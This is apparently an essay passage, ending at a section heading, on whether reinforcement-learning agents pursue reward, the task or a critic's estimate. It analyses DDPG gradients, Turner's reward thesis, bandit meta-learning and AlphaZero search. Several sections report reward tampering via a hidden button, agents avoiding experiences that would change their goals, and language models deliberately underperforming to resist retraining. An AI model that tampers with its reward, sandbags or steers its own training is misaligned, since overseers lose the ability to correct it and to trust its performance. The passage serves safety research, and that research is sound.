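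Turner illustrated the difference in motives with a story in another 2022 essay, written with Garrett Baker. A mother wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, he comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares about how highly his mother would rate his plans. Both boys study at first. As the second boy gets smarter, he finds ways to get high ratings that have nothing to do with school. Turner and Baker criticize building an agent that is motivated by a grader's output, but they say they don't object to using a grader in training to make an agent care about the thing being graded. In a discussion of the essay, one participant described an agent that learned to do a backflip from human ratings. The participant said the goal stored in its weights is to do a backflip, not to find out what the raters like and maximize that.

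DDPG trains its actor through its critic's gradient. The actor never receives the critic's output, so deleting the critic after training doesn't change the actor's behavior.

The update also leaves out part of what the critic computes. If f(s) is any quantity that depends only on the state, then

∇ₐ[Q(s, a) + f(s)] = ∇ₐQ(s, a).

Adding 100 to the critic's estimate whenever the robot is next to the bin would not change the actor's updates in those states, because the updates depend on how the estimate changes with the action, not on how high it is. The higher estimate would still affect earlier actions if the program used it in the critic's targets, since it would raise the critic's estimates for actions that take the robot to the bin.

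Turner had already extended his argument from reward to loss signals, writing that they too change a network's computations without expressing a goal. For example, a network might be trained by supervised learning, with exact gradients, to sort photographs into cans and bottles. If a bug later assigns zero loss whenever the network answers "bottle", the trained network will still label cans correctly unless further training changes it. The exact gradients made it good at sorting but gave it no tendency to seek a low loss. By the same reasoning, exact gradients from a critic give an actor no tendency to seek high estimates beyond the actions it has learned.

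### When the actor and critic share an encoder

Some designs connect the two networks more closely. When a robot learns from camera images, the actor and critic often share an encoder, a set of layers that turns each image into a short list of features. In pathwise methods, designers commonly let only the critic's training change the encoder. The actor then chooses its actions using features learned for predicting future reward.

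This weakens Turner's argument that early in training there would be little reward-related computation to reinforce. With a shared encoder, something that tracks expected return is probably among the actor's inputs from the start. The actor can come to rely on it whether or not it helps, as the robot in the earlier example came to rely on blue walls.

But the robot can't tell from an estimate of how well things are going which action would make them go better. An actor might use the feature as a cue, such as by reaching farther when the estimate is high. To pursue a high estimate, it would have to predict how different actions would change the estimate and choose among them on that basis. The feature is also unlikely to represent reward itself. The encoder learns to represent whatever predicts reward in training, such as a can near a bin or, in CoinRun, the wall at the end of the level. It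 would represent the button that issues reward only if the button was visible and helped to predict reward.

Sharing an encoder isn't specific to pathwise training, as designers often share one in PPO too. But pathwise training adds a hazard of its own. If φ is the encoder's output, the quantity that the actor's step raises is Q(φ, μ(φ)), and its slope with respect to φ has two parts:

∂Q/∂φ + ∂Q/∂a · ∂μ/∂φ.

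The term ∂Q/∂a · ∂μ/∂φ improves the features so that the actor chooses better actions. The term ∂Q/∂φ raises the critic's estimate by changing the critic's input features, without changing the action. Suppose one feature is 1 when the robot is holding a can at the bin and 0 when it is not, and the critic's estimate is 0.8 times this feature. The slope with respect to the feature is then 0.8 in every state. Repeated steps would raise the feature in an empty corridor too, until the critic's estimate there was as high as when the robot is holding a can at the bin.

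If the actor's gradient reached the encoder, it would change the encoder to produce higher estimates, even though the robot had done nothing to earn them. Designers prevent this by blocking the gradient. Without the block, refitting the critic to recorded rewards would work against the change. Even if the score did rise this way, the training program would have inflated it without the policy choosing to, and the altered features might make the policy act worse.

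### A choice between reward, the task and the critic's estimate

Turner's test offers a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. Testing an actor trained through a critic requires a third option, one that the critic overrates. Suppose the robot chooses a direction d between −1 and 1. At −1 it reaches a button that issues a reward of 1 while the can stays on the floor (option A). At 0 it carries the can to the bin, but someone has switched off the reward (option B). At 1 it drives to an empty stretch of corridor, where it neither moves the can nor gets a reward (option C). Each option ends the episode.

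| Option | Reward | Task | Critic's estimate at first | Estimate with data on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: press the button | 1 | not done | 0.2 | 1 |
| B: deliver the can | 0 | done | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: drive to the empty stretch | 0 | not done | 1.5 | 0 |

The first estimates could easily arise in practice. The robot has delivered many cans for a reward, so the critic rates delivery highly. The robot has never pressed the button, and the critic has extrapolated badly in rating the empty stretch. A reward optimizer chooses A, and an agent that pursues the task chooses B.

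An actor trained against this critic until its output stops changing chooses C. A smooth curve through the three estimates is Q(d) = 0.9 + 0.65d − 0.05d², which slopes upward over the whole range, so the updates move the actor to d = 1 wherever it starts. SAC would reach nearly the same result. With only these three options and a temperature of 0.2, the policy that maximizes SAC's objective would choose C about 95% of the time, B about 5% and A about 0.1%.

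At this stage, Christiano's argument leads to a different conclusion for the actor's loss than for reward. The loss is −1.5 for the empty stretch (C), −0.9 for the task (B) and −0.2 for the button (A), so the selection pressure on the actor favours the task over the button, even though the button gives reward and the task doesn't. The critic's lack of experience with the button protects against reward-seeking here, but its error about the empty stretch leads the robot to do something useless.

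Suppose the robot tries all three options many times with the reward still switched off for deliveries, and the program refits the critic. The estimates become 1, 0 and 0, so A is rated highest. The curve through them is 0.5d² − 0.5d, which slopes upward toward A at d = 0. If the robot had been delivering cans at that point, continued training would move it to the button.

The actor that had moved to C might not follow. At d = 1, the same curve slopes upward toward 1, so the updates keep the actor there, although the critic's estimates for all three options are now correct. More data from directions in between would flatten this false slope, but a flat slope would not move a deterministic actor either. Only an actor that starts below d = 0.5, or explores widely enough, reaches the button. As before, the actor is trained to increase the critic's estimate but does not reach its maximum.

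The result also depends on whether the robot can see that the reward for deliveries is turned off. If it can't, the critic averages over rewarded and unrewarded deliveries. If 99 deliveries in 100 earn a reward of 1, the critic's estimate for delivery is 0.99, only 0.01 below its estimate for the button. Turner and Christiano also disagreed about whether the robot would ever collect data on the button.

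One could call the actor that chose C a critic optimizer. By analogy with Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which depends only on an agent's choices, a critic optimizer would reliably choose a higher critic estimate over both the task and reward. The actor fits this definition in the choice above, and probably would in most states in the buffer, as long as the critic stays fixed and the actor doesn't get stuck at a different peak in the critic's estimates.

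The "reliably" condition is harder to satisfy. In 2025, Turner wrote that to prove his prediction about reward wrong, a system trained with standard reinforcement learning would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse contexts and try to influence the reward signal itself. No update has fitted the actor's choices to the critic's estimates in states outside the buffer, so the two may disagree there, as PPO's actor and critic did on the far side of the CoinRun wall.

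The same limit would appear within the buffer if the designer stopped training and edited the critic to rate delivery at 2. The actor would still drive to the empty stretch, whereas an agent that pursued the critic's current estimate would deliver the can. The actor has kept a set of actions that the critic once rated highly. By Turner's definition, an actor that had learned to press the button could count as a reward optimizer if it pressed buttons, pulled levers and edited scores in enough different places. It would not need any idea of reward, but it would need some way to recognize what these situations have in common.

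## Rewards the agent has never collected

The critic rated the button above the can and the empty stretch only after the robot had pressed it many times. Turner doubts that a capable agent would ever press it enough times for the critic to learn this.

His argument starts from proofs that certain algorithms find the best policy for a given reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of value estimates for every state and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's current state, and the best policy would be to go and get it. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, such proofs are weak evidence about real agents because their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

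Without the guarantee, training can only work from the experience the agent has had. If the robot has never pressed the button that issues reward, there is no press to reinforce. It might still bump into the button by accident early on, so Turner proposes keeping the button away until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then he expects the robot to care about trash being in the bin and so to leave the button alone. In the thread with Christiano, Turner agreed that an agent forced to press the button would come to seek reward. His claim was mostly about exploration and the agent's influence over its own training.

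Christiano did not think exploration mattered much. He argued that unless designers take extraordinary care with the reward, it already differs from the task in ordinary training, so the agent needs no unusual experience to learn the difference. Another participant replied that the reward and the task might agree closely enough in the first examples for the agent to come to want the task. A smart agent could then avoid situations where the two differ. This reply works better for a button, which the robot can walk past, than for raters who slightly prefer cans set down with a flourish, because the robot meets those raters in every episode.

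### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner gave Christiano an example of an agent that steers its own training. Rewards of 1 have trained it to get raspberries. It now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end, worth a reward of 100. The agent understands that reaching the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze. If training uses only the agent's own experience, the expected update toward blueberries is zero despite the larger reward.

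One participant found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and a sensible planner would go for the blueberry. The participant bet that EfficientZero would do so. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced this algorithm, which builds on MuZero, an earlier algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. EfficientZero reached a median of 116% of human performance on a benchmark that allows little practice on each Atari game.

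Someone else defended Turner's example, saying that a learned value function also guides such planners, and raspberries might have shaped it to differ from the reward. The first participant answered that EfficientZero has a value function too, and that this mismatch is possible but need not be common. Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment. Turner said he had only meant to show that such avoidance is possible, and he wasn't sure when it would happen.

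Another participant noted that an earlier paper on learned goals seemed to predict the reverse, that an agent that likes raspberries would take the blueberry to prevent training from changing it. Which prediction is right may depend on what training strengthens. If it strengthens each motive that led to a reward, eating blueberries makes the agent like blueberries. If it keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, an agent that likes raspberries avoids being discarded by collecting as much reward as it can.

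Avoiding the maze works only if the agent's own behaviour determines the training data. This is true of REINFORCE, but the replay buffers of DDPG, TD3 and SAC may also contain data from human demonstrations or another policy.

### A button six standard deviations away

Suppose the action is a single number a, and the policy draws it from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Actions up to 8 return −(a − 2)², so the best of them is 2, with a return of 0. Any action above 8 presses the button and returns 50.

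The button is six standard deviations above the mean, so the policy presses it about once in a billion tries. In practice REINFORCE never samples a press, so all its updates come from ordinary returns, and these updates average to zero when the mean is 2.

More samples would not help much. The exact gradient of the expected return includes the button, but at a mean of 2 the button adds only about 0.0000005 to it. If the mean rises by 0.0000003, the pull back toward 2 cancels that contribution. The policy is then at a local maximum, and to reach the much higher return, the mean would have to pass through values with lower expected return.

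The result depends heavily on how widely the policy explores. The table shows where the policy's mean ends up if it starts at 2 and follows the exact gradient with a fixed standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Average tries per press | Slope at a mean of 2 | Where the mean ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.0000005 | almost exactly 2 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 0.008 | 2.004 |
| 2 | 740 | 0.21 | about 2.13 |
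| 3 | 44 | 1.9 | past 8 |

At a standard deviation of 2, the policy collects the reward of 50 about once every 740 tries and still doesn't learn to seek it. A slightly higher mean makes presses more frequent, but ordinary returns fall faster than the returns from presses rise. At a standard deviation of 3, the gradient points toward the button at every mean from 2 to 8.

The pathwise update gives the same averages if the critic is accurate and replaces the jump at 8 with a steep ramp. So using the critic's gradient doesn't by itself lead the actor to the button. Any difference must come from what the critic learned from other sources and how well it learned it.

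### When the critic has seen someone else press it

If the buffer contains a demonstrator's presses, the critic can learn that an action of 9 returns 50 even though the actor has never tried it. Turner's point that an agent isn't updated on experiences it hasn't had then applies to the buffer as a whole, not to the actor's own history. Whether the actor moves toward 9 depends on the shape of the critic's estimate between 2 and 8.

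Low estimates between the actor's current action and the button can keep the actor from reaching the button. If the critic matches −(a − 2)² everywhere below the button, its slope at 2 is zero, so a deterministic actor at 2 stays there even though the critic's estimate is 0 at 2 and 50 at the button. An actor with a standard deviation of 1 also settles near 2, unless its mean starts above about 6.3, where the average slope over its actions begins to point toward the button.

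A Q-learning agent with the same critic would press the button immediately, because pressing it has the highest estimate. In this case, an actor trained by gradient steps is less likely to seek the reward than an agent that searches all the critic's estimates.

A less accurate critic can lead the actor to the button. For example, a critic might be fitted to six records: the actions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with returns of −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4, and one press at 9 with a return of 50. The straight line that fits them best has a slope of about 6. With a step size of 0.01, each update raises the actor's output by about 0.06, so an actor that starts at 2 passes 8 after about 100 updates. Even the best-fitting parabola slopes upward at 2, by about 0.4.

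A neural network can fit more complicated shapes than either curve, so it might learn the valley, especially with data from it. If the robot keeps acting while it trains, it will try actions such as 5 and 6 on the way to the button, and their returns of −9 and −16 may correct the critic in time to turn the actor back. With only the old records, the actor reaches the button because the critic is wrong about the actions in between.

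If the data contains no button presses, the critic has to extrapolate beyond the actions in the buffer. If it is accurate around 2, its slope there is still zero, and errors farther away don't affect the actor. If its slope at 2 is wrong, the actor can drift to actions nobody has tried, as the robot did when it drove to the empty stretch. It might reach the button by accident, but nothing in the data makes that direction more likely than the opposite one. If it does, the program records the reward of 50, and the critic can learn from it. Critic error can therefore provide some exploration.

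The same reasoning applies to longer tasks such as the blueberry maze. Suppose the buffer holds a demonstrator's walk to the blueberry and the discount is 0.9. The critic learns to rate the last step at 100. The program also trains the actor at that stored state, so the actor can learn to take the last step without ever having been there. Once it has learned this, the critic's target for the previous step becomes 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the target for the step before that becomes 81. In this way, the actor can learn the route backwards from the blueberry.

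The process stops at any state where the actor is stuck on a lower peak. DDPG's target uses the action the actor would take next, so if the actor would turn back at some point in the maze, the blueberry's value doesn't spread to earlier states. Value iteration and Q-learning targets use the best-rated next action, so the value spreads even if the current policy wouldn't take that action.

An agent that wants to keep its preference for raspberries can't protect it by staying out of the maze if the buffer already contains the route. Its best protection might be to act as the critic recommends. The critic's estimate has zero slope at a peak, so the update doesn't change the actor's weights there, whatever the agent's reason for choosing that action. This behavior is closer to the prediction that the agent would take the blueberry. Anyone following Turner's advice to keep the button away from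 the agent would also need to keep other agents' presses out of the buffer.

### A hidden button for a robot arm

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested TD3 in a setup similar to Turner's button. A simulated arm gets more reward the closer its tip is to a target, whose position is random in each episode. They added a one-time reward of 50 for keeping the tip inside a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps. The region represents a button that the robot can hold down to tamper with its reward.

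Random actions are very unlikely to keep the arm still for so long. But in some episode the target fell inside the region by chance, and the arm stayed there because that was its task. TD3 consistently discovered the extra reward this way and then exploited it. An agent may therefore find a reward by doing its task well, without trying unusual actions, so it is harder to keep a robot away from the button if its work takes it there.

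They also built a version of TD3 that behaves somewhat like the raspberry agent. When an experience brings a reward that a learned reward model did not predict, the program makes two copies of the agent, trains one with the new experience and the other without it, and scores both using the agent's current reward model and critic. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and resets the environment. This version rejected the experiences with the hidden button and did about as well on the real task as TD3 trained without the false reward.

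Their other tests show how much this kind of self-protection requires:

- The agent needs to have learned something worth protecting. In a small grid world, an agent with no earlier training on harmless data exploited a false reward just as the ordinary agent did. With 300 steps of such training, every run avoided it.
- It also has to look far enough ahead. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably work, because by the time the policy changed, the critic and the reward model already rated the new behaviour highly.

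The filter isn't always necessary. In five of the seven environments, freezing the reward model after early training and learning from its predictions worked as well as training on the true reward.

These results support one part of Turner's example, that an agent can keep improving at its task while refusing experiences that would change its goals. But Opryshko and colleagues wrote the refusal into the training program. Ordinary TD3, which has no such step, learned to exploit the reward. They also didn't add another policy's button presses to the buffer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a critic's gradient can move an actor across a region of low value estimates.

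### Policies that hold back their own exploration

The raspberry agent has a counterpart in recent work on language models. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study whether a model could deliberately limit what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence how training changes it. They fine-tuned models to underperform on certain tasks, then tried to train the ability back with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

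Some of the models resisted retraining. Models that were only weakly trained to underperform, or only instructed to, mostly recovered. Models that made varied mistakes were easier to retrain than models that followed one fixed rule, because GRPO gets no signal from a question when all the answers to it earn the same reward. Training was harder to resist on tasks with finer-grained scores, because different answers earned different amounts.

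Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that they had not trained to resist. With only minimal information about their training, these models rarely underperformed on purpose to influence it. With more information, some reasoned about doing so and a few did, but many that considered it did not. The experiments show that a model can resist this kind of training, but provide little evidence that current models do so unprompted.

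A policy can also persistently avoid something without intending to influence its training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues break the removal of an unwanted behaviour into five steps. Training has to present situations that prompt the behaviour, the policy has to deviate from it at least occasionally, the deviation has to change the reward, the reward has to change the policy, and the change has to carry over to other situations. If any step fails, the behaviour can survive. An action far from anything the policy normally does, such as entering a particular password, will never come up by accident. The same is true of the button six standard deviations away, and the policy in that example doesn't model its training.

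A critic trained on other policies' data could supply the variation that the actor's own actions lack. If a robot always outputs exactly 2, REINFORCE learns nothing, because every try earns the same return. But if the buffer holds the six records above and the critic fits a straight line to them, DDPG moves the actor toward 8, even though the actor never varied its actions. DDPG and TD3 also add exploration noise from outside the network, so the actor can't switch it off, though small noise won't reach a distant button.

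A critic would help less with a language model, because developers mostly train these models with score-function updates. Suppose the model gives a good answer a probability of one in a billion, and an accurate critic rates that answer 1 and all others 0. Even if the update averages over every possible answer instead of sampling, the gradient on the good answer's logit is its probability times its advantage, or about one billionth. Supervised training on that answer gives a gradient of almost 1, because it raises the answer's log-probability directly.

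This fits what Jang and colleagues found when they trained their resistant models on examples of good answers. The suppressed abilities came back quickly, in one case after ten training steps. Demonstrations can therefore overcome under-exploration when the program trains the policy to imitate them. If the program uses them only to train a critic, the policy may still never give the demonstrated answers.

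Brown and colleagues suggest that value estimates might help by showing which actions made an outcome better than expected, but warn that a capable model might learn to exploit the estimates. Jang and colleagues used GRPO for all the reinforcement learning retraining in their final experiments, so whether an off-policy critic would break the resistance remains untested.

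## Agents that consult rewards or value estimates while acting

DDPG, TD3 and SAC use their critics only during training. After that, the actor runs alone and usually sees only the state. Other systems take in rewards or value estimates while they act, and this can affect what they pursue more than the choice of update rule does. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI research, has argued this point against Turner in several threads. He agrees that REINFORCE contains no model of an environment and no plan for getting reward, but argues that it can train a network that has both. In his view, an algorithm's not optimizing reward doesn't imply that the systems it trains don't either. Evolution, for example, works by blind selection, but it produced people who plan many moves ahead to win at Go.

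### Two networks and two arms

Branwen's example is a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, called arms. At first the left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0, and a network with no inputs learns through REINFORCE to pull left almost every time. Then someone swaps the rewards. The network keeps pulling left indefinitely if its weights are frozen, and slowly learns to pull right if training resumes.

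The network can be slow to adapt after the swap. Suppose it has one weight θ and pulls left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 5, it pulls left 99.3% of the time. Without a baseline, a pull that earns 0 changes nothing, so the network learns only from its rare pulls of the right arm. The first comes after about 150 tries on average. With a step size of 0.5, the network takes about 400 tries to prefer the right arm.

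The second network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. Branwen also trains it with REINFORCE, but it receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the old arm a few times (he suggests five), earns nothing, and then switches to the other arm, even though its weights are frozen. He describes the network as having learned a Bayesian model of the bandit that tracks the probability that a swap has happened.

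Suppose the better arm gives a reward 75% of the time, the worse arm gives one 25% of the time, and the arms have a 1% chance of swapping before each pull. After a run of rewards, the probability that the agent is on the worse arm is about 1.5%. A failure is three times as likely on the worse arm as on the better one, so four failures in a row raise that probability successively to 5%, 15%, 35% and 61%. An agent trying to get the most reward should switch arms after the fourth failure.

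The recurrent network can learn this rule only if the arms' rewards also changed during training. If the left arm had always given the reward, a network that ignored its rewards would have earned just as much, and no update would have favoured using them. Branwen also points out that a one-line rule that counts recent rewards could replace the recurrent network here with a tiny fraction of the computation. Switching arms therefore shows that a policy responds to reward, but not that it contains a model or a plan.

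### Measured versions of the bandit

Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning. A slow algorithm changes the network's weights over many tasks, and the resulting network learns quickly within each new task by changing its internal state. Two papers described the approach in November 2016. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2016) trained a recurrent network with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a score-function method. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman et al., 2016) used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. Both gave the network its previous action and reward as inputs.

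One experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to Branwen's example. Their bandit had two arms that gave reward with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p changed during each episode of 100 pulls, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. With its weights frozen, the trained network lost less reward than Thompson sampling, UCB and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. The network also adapted faster when the reward probabilities changed faster. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show the method's potential more than its typical performance.

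Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice and recurrent networks on a task with two water spouts. The spouts' chances of being loaded with a reward swapped every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. The networks' weights stayed fixed throughout each 500-trial session, yet their choices followed recent rewards. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the agent chose it, so a neglected spout became steadily more likely to hold a reward. The networks learned to alternate between the spouts, but the mice did not.

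Duan and colleagues compared their network with hand-designed bandit algorithms on 1,000 new bandits with random payoff probabilities. The table gives the average total reward in two of their settings.

| Method | 10 arms, 100 pulls | 50 arms, 500 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.9 | 249.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 76.7 | 427.2 |
| UCB1 | 82.4 | 457.6 |
| Gittins index | 82.8 | 463.7 |
| Recurrent network | 83.5 | 438.9 |

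In the harder setting, the recurrent network performed about 5% worse than the Gittins index, which is the optimal method for a closely related problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins index, it performed equally well. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find it. This supports Turner's view that training often fails to reach the policy with the highest reward, even when reward is the only thing to pursue.

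### Whether these networks pursue reward

When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, the networks' performance fell to chance. These networks use reward while acting, unlike the can-carrying robot's actor.

They also do more than repeat whatever came before a reward. In one task, nine arms gave a reward of 1 and a hidden target arm gave 5. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm was the target. Each episode had five pulls. Trying the other ten arms one by one until the target turns up earns 11 on average, while pulling the eleventh arm first and then the target four times earns about 20.6. The trained network used the second strategy, even though this meant starting every episode with the arm that gave the smallest reward.

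In another task, one action led to room A three times in four and to room B otherwise, and a second action reversed these odds. One room usually gave a reward and the other rarely did. Suppose an agent takes the second action, lands in room A by chance and gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions takes the second action again, while an agent that uses the odds switches to the first, which leads to room A more often. The network chose like the agent that uses the odds, which neuroscientists conventionally read as a sign of planning with a model. Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations are possible. A network could make the same choices using a learned rule that combines the last action, room and reward, without simulating future steps.

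Other results by Wang and colleagues count against calling these networks general reward optimizers. They trained some networks on bandits where the two arms' payoff probabilities always added up to 1, so a bad result on one arm was evidence that the other was better. On bandits with independent arms, these networks did worse than networks trained on that kind of bandit. They had learned a strategy for getting reward that suited one family of problems, and they kept using it on problems it didn't suit.

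A bandit cannot settle Turner's question, because its task is to get reward. For the corridor robot, getting reward and doing the task can differ. Suppose the designer trains a robot with a recurrent network in many corridors. Some corridors reward binning cans and others reward binning bottles, and the robot sees its reward after each delivery. It would probably learn to try one of each and continue with whichever was rewarded. If it later bumped into the button that issues reward, it might keep pressing it without any further training. If every corridor had rewarded cans, the network could have done the task without using its reward input, and an accidental press would probably not change the robot's behavior.

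Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach is also harder to follow with such a robot. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training a policy for its total reward over several episodes of the same task implicitly encourages it to explore the task quickly. Training would therefore favour robots that test unfamiliar objects early.

A recurrent actor trained through a critic's gradient instead of the score-function update would benefit from using its reward history for the same reasons, as long as the critic received that history too. Neither kind of agent optimizes the critic's output while acting. A2C trains a value estimate alongside the policy but doesn't use it to choose actions. The network responds to the rewards in its input, so it would follow false rewards if someone supplied them.

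### An actor that receives the critic's error

A critic can also keep running after training and send a signal to the actor. In *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc*, Parker, Baidya and colleagues (2022) built such a system to model reward learning in the mouse brain. Mice chose between two levers. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the better lever changed without warning. In the model, a critic network estimated value from recordings of the mice's neurons. The program computed the gap between that estimate and what happened next, much like the error used to train an ordinary critic, and gave it to a recurrent actor as an input. All weights stayed fixed while the model did the task.

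The actor switched levers soon after the payoffs changed. Its internal activity depended most on the product of past choices and the critic's errors, and each trial's influence faded over about three trials. When Parker and colleagues disrupted the critic's input on some trials, the model's choices on those trials stayed the same, but its later choices depended less on whether the disrupted trials had been rewarded. Unlike a trained DDPG actor, this one needs its critic in order to adapt.

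Still, the actor does not compare possible actions by the critic's estimates. It has learned to act on a positive error as evidence that its last choice was a good one. It does not optimize the critic's output here either, although an inflated error signal could mislead it.

### Choosing among sampled actions by critic score

The statement comes closer to the truth when the program samples several actions from the policy, has the critic rate each, and executes the one with the highest rating. This method suits policies that are hard to train through a critic's gradient, such as diffusion models, because the critic only has to rate finished actions. Language-model developers use a similar method, best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. One participant in a thread about Turner's thesis thought it reasonable to say that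 best-of-n sampling optimizes for reward, since it searches for the highest-scoring answer.

How closely the system follows the critic depends on N. Suppose the robot's frozen policy delivers the can 90% of the time, drives to the empty stretch of corridor 9% of the time and presses the reward button 1% of the time. The early critic from the three-way choice above rates these actions 0.9, 1.5 and 0.2. If one delivery in a hundred goes unrewarded, an accurate critic rates them 0.99, 0 and 1.

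| Actions sampled | Early critic: robot drives to the empty stretch | Accurate critic: robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The accurate critic rates the button only 0.01 above delivery, but the program always takes the highest-rated option, so it still chooses the button. Replacing the critic changes the robot's behaviour immediately, without retraining the policy.

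The policy still limits what the critic can choose. Choosing among N sampled actions makes any action at most N times as likely as it was under the policy alone. The policy had about a one-in-a-billion chance of sampling the button six standard deviations away, so 100 samples would raise the chance of choosing it to at most one in ten million. "The critic's output is what it optimizes" is therefore literally true of the choice among the sampled actions, but not of the process that proposes them.

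Choosing the highest-rated proposal also favours proposals that the critic overrates. Suppose the true values of the policy's proposals vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the critic's errors have the same standard deviation. The highest-rated of ten proposals has an average rating of about 0.72 and an average true value of about 0.61, so half of the apparent gain over 0.5 is real. With an accurate critic, the true value would average 0.65.

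In a one-dimensional test by Schramm and colleagues in 2025, training the critic on slopes as well as values reduced the policy's error roughly twelvefold. The policy had no weights of its own, so the improvement came entirely from the more accurate critic. However, the policy considered the whole range of actions instead of a sample.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, looks further ahead by simulating many ways the game might continue before each move, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win from a given position. At each step of a simulation, the program favors moves with high average estimates, adding a bonus for moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program averages that estimate into every position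 along the path. If the game ends first, the program uses the actual result instead. Training then teaches the network to predict the outcomes of the program's games and to suggest the moves that the search preferred.

Branwen holds that such a system optimizes reward in every sense that matters. He argues that a long enough search covers the whole game and every line of play ends in a true result, so the network's errors no longer affect the choice of move. He compares the network to a cache, which stores earlier results to avoid recomputing them but doesn't change what a program computes. As evidence, he describes how Go and chess programs of this kind play. They give up territory or pieces when ahead to make a win more certain, and take large risks when behind. Their reward depends only on winning, and they don't pursue intermediate goals such as capturing pieces for their own sake.

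Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if it searches for reward directly, as when a program works backwards from every possible end of a game. He says the same of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and that nobody could run. But he thinks AlphaZero gets most of its strength from its learned evaluator, and he notes that it plays extremely well even without search. In his view, an evaluator trained on reward may have learned to track something that correlated with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger", and a search guided by the evaluator would then optimize that.

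Both views can be right, depending on how far the program searches. Suppose the program can capture a piece, and the evaluator rates the resulting position at 0.6 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A quiet move leads to a position rated 0.2. The capture loses by force five moves later, while the quiet move wins. A search that stops after two moves picks the capture because of its higher rating. A search that follows both lines to the end picks the quiet move, regardless of the ratings.

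Branwen's argument is about unlimited search, which no program comes close to in most positions. At about 35 legal moves per turn, a chess game of 80 turns, counting both players, has roughly 10^123 possible continuations. Early in a game, almost every simulation therefore ends in an estimate, and AlphaZero chooses moves that lead to positions its evaluator rates highly. At this stage, "the critic's output is what it optimizes" is close to literally true. The description becomes less accurate near the end of a game, as more simulations reach actual results, which replace the estimates.

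His argument also needs a correct model of what each move does. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, but MuZero has to learn a model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model could not effectively evaluate policies unlike those seen in training, which limited how much planning could improve on the current policy. Longer search with such a model converges on what the model predicts, even where the predictions are wrong.

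The style of play Branwen cites does not settle the matter, because winning and reward always coincide in Go, and Turner lists winning itself among the possible correlates. If a fault made the training computer issue a reward of 1 after every game, won or lost, and training had already stopped, AlphaZero would still play to win, since its search uses the result of the game as the rules define it. Even with unlimited search, it would optimize the scoring rule its programmers wrote into the search. It would not plan to change the number the training computer issues, because no move on the board can do that.

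### Byrnes on planning with a learned value function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued in reply to claims like Branwen's that a planning agent usually evaluates the futures it imagines with its learned value function, without consulting the reward function. The agent is therefore trying to get a high value from that function, in the sense that it makes plans to do so. Byrnes interprets AlphaZero this way, except when a game is about to end.

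Byrnes expects the same of future AI systems that plan with a learned model. Such a system might have a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope and need to decide whether to pursue it. He can't see how anyone would write a reward function that scores an idea that vague, but a learned value function could easily score it. He says whether training brings the value function closer to reward depends on the algorithm and the environment. A capable system would operate in a changing world with far too many possible actions to explore, and some of its mistakes would be irreversible, so its value function could keep differing from reward in important ways.

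A planner of this kind literally optimizes the critic's output when it acts, though only among the plans it considers. It starts delivering cans as soon as the designer edits the critic to rate delivery highest, so it passes the test that the DDPG actor failed.

The planner also depends on its critic in situations that training never covered. While a DDPG actor would only apply the policy it had already learned, a planner searches for the plan its critic rates highest in each new situation. It is therefore more likely to find the critic's mistakes, which no rewards have corrected there. Turner and Baker warned about this kind of search for high ratings in their story of the second boy.

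However, a planner that chooses plans by their estimated value need not favor plans that raise its future estimates. Suppose the robot could overwrite the file that stores its critic, so that every future estimate would be 1,000. The robot evaluates this plan with the critic it has now. If that critic learned from rewards for binned cans, its training gives it no particular tendency to rate an overwritten file highly, and it may give a low rating to a corridor full of undelivered cans. The robot would overwrite the file only if its current critic happened to overrate doing so or had learned that tampering leads to reward.

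## What experiments on trained systems show

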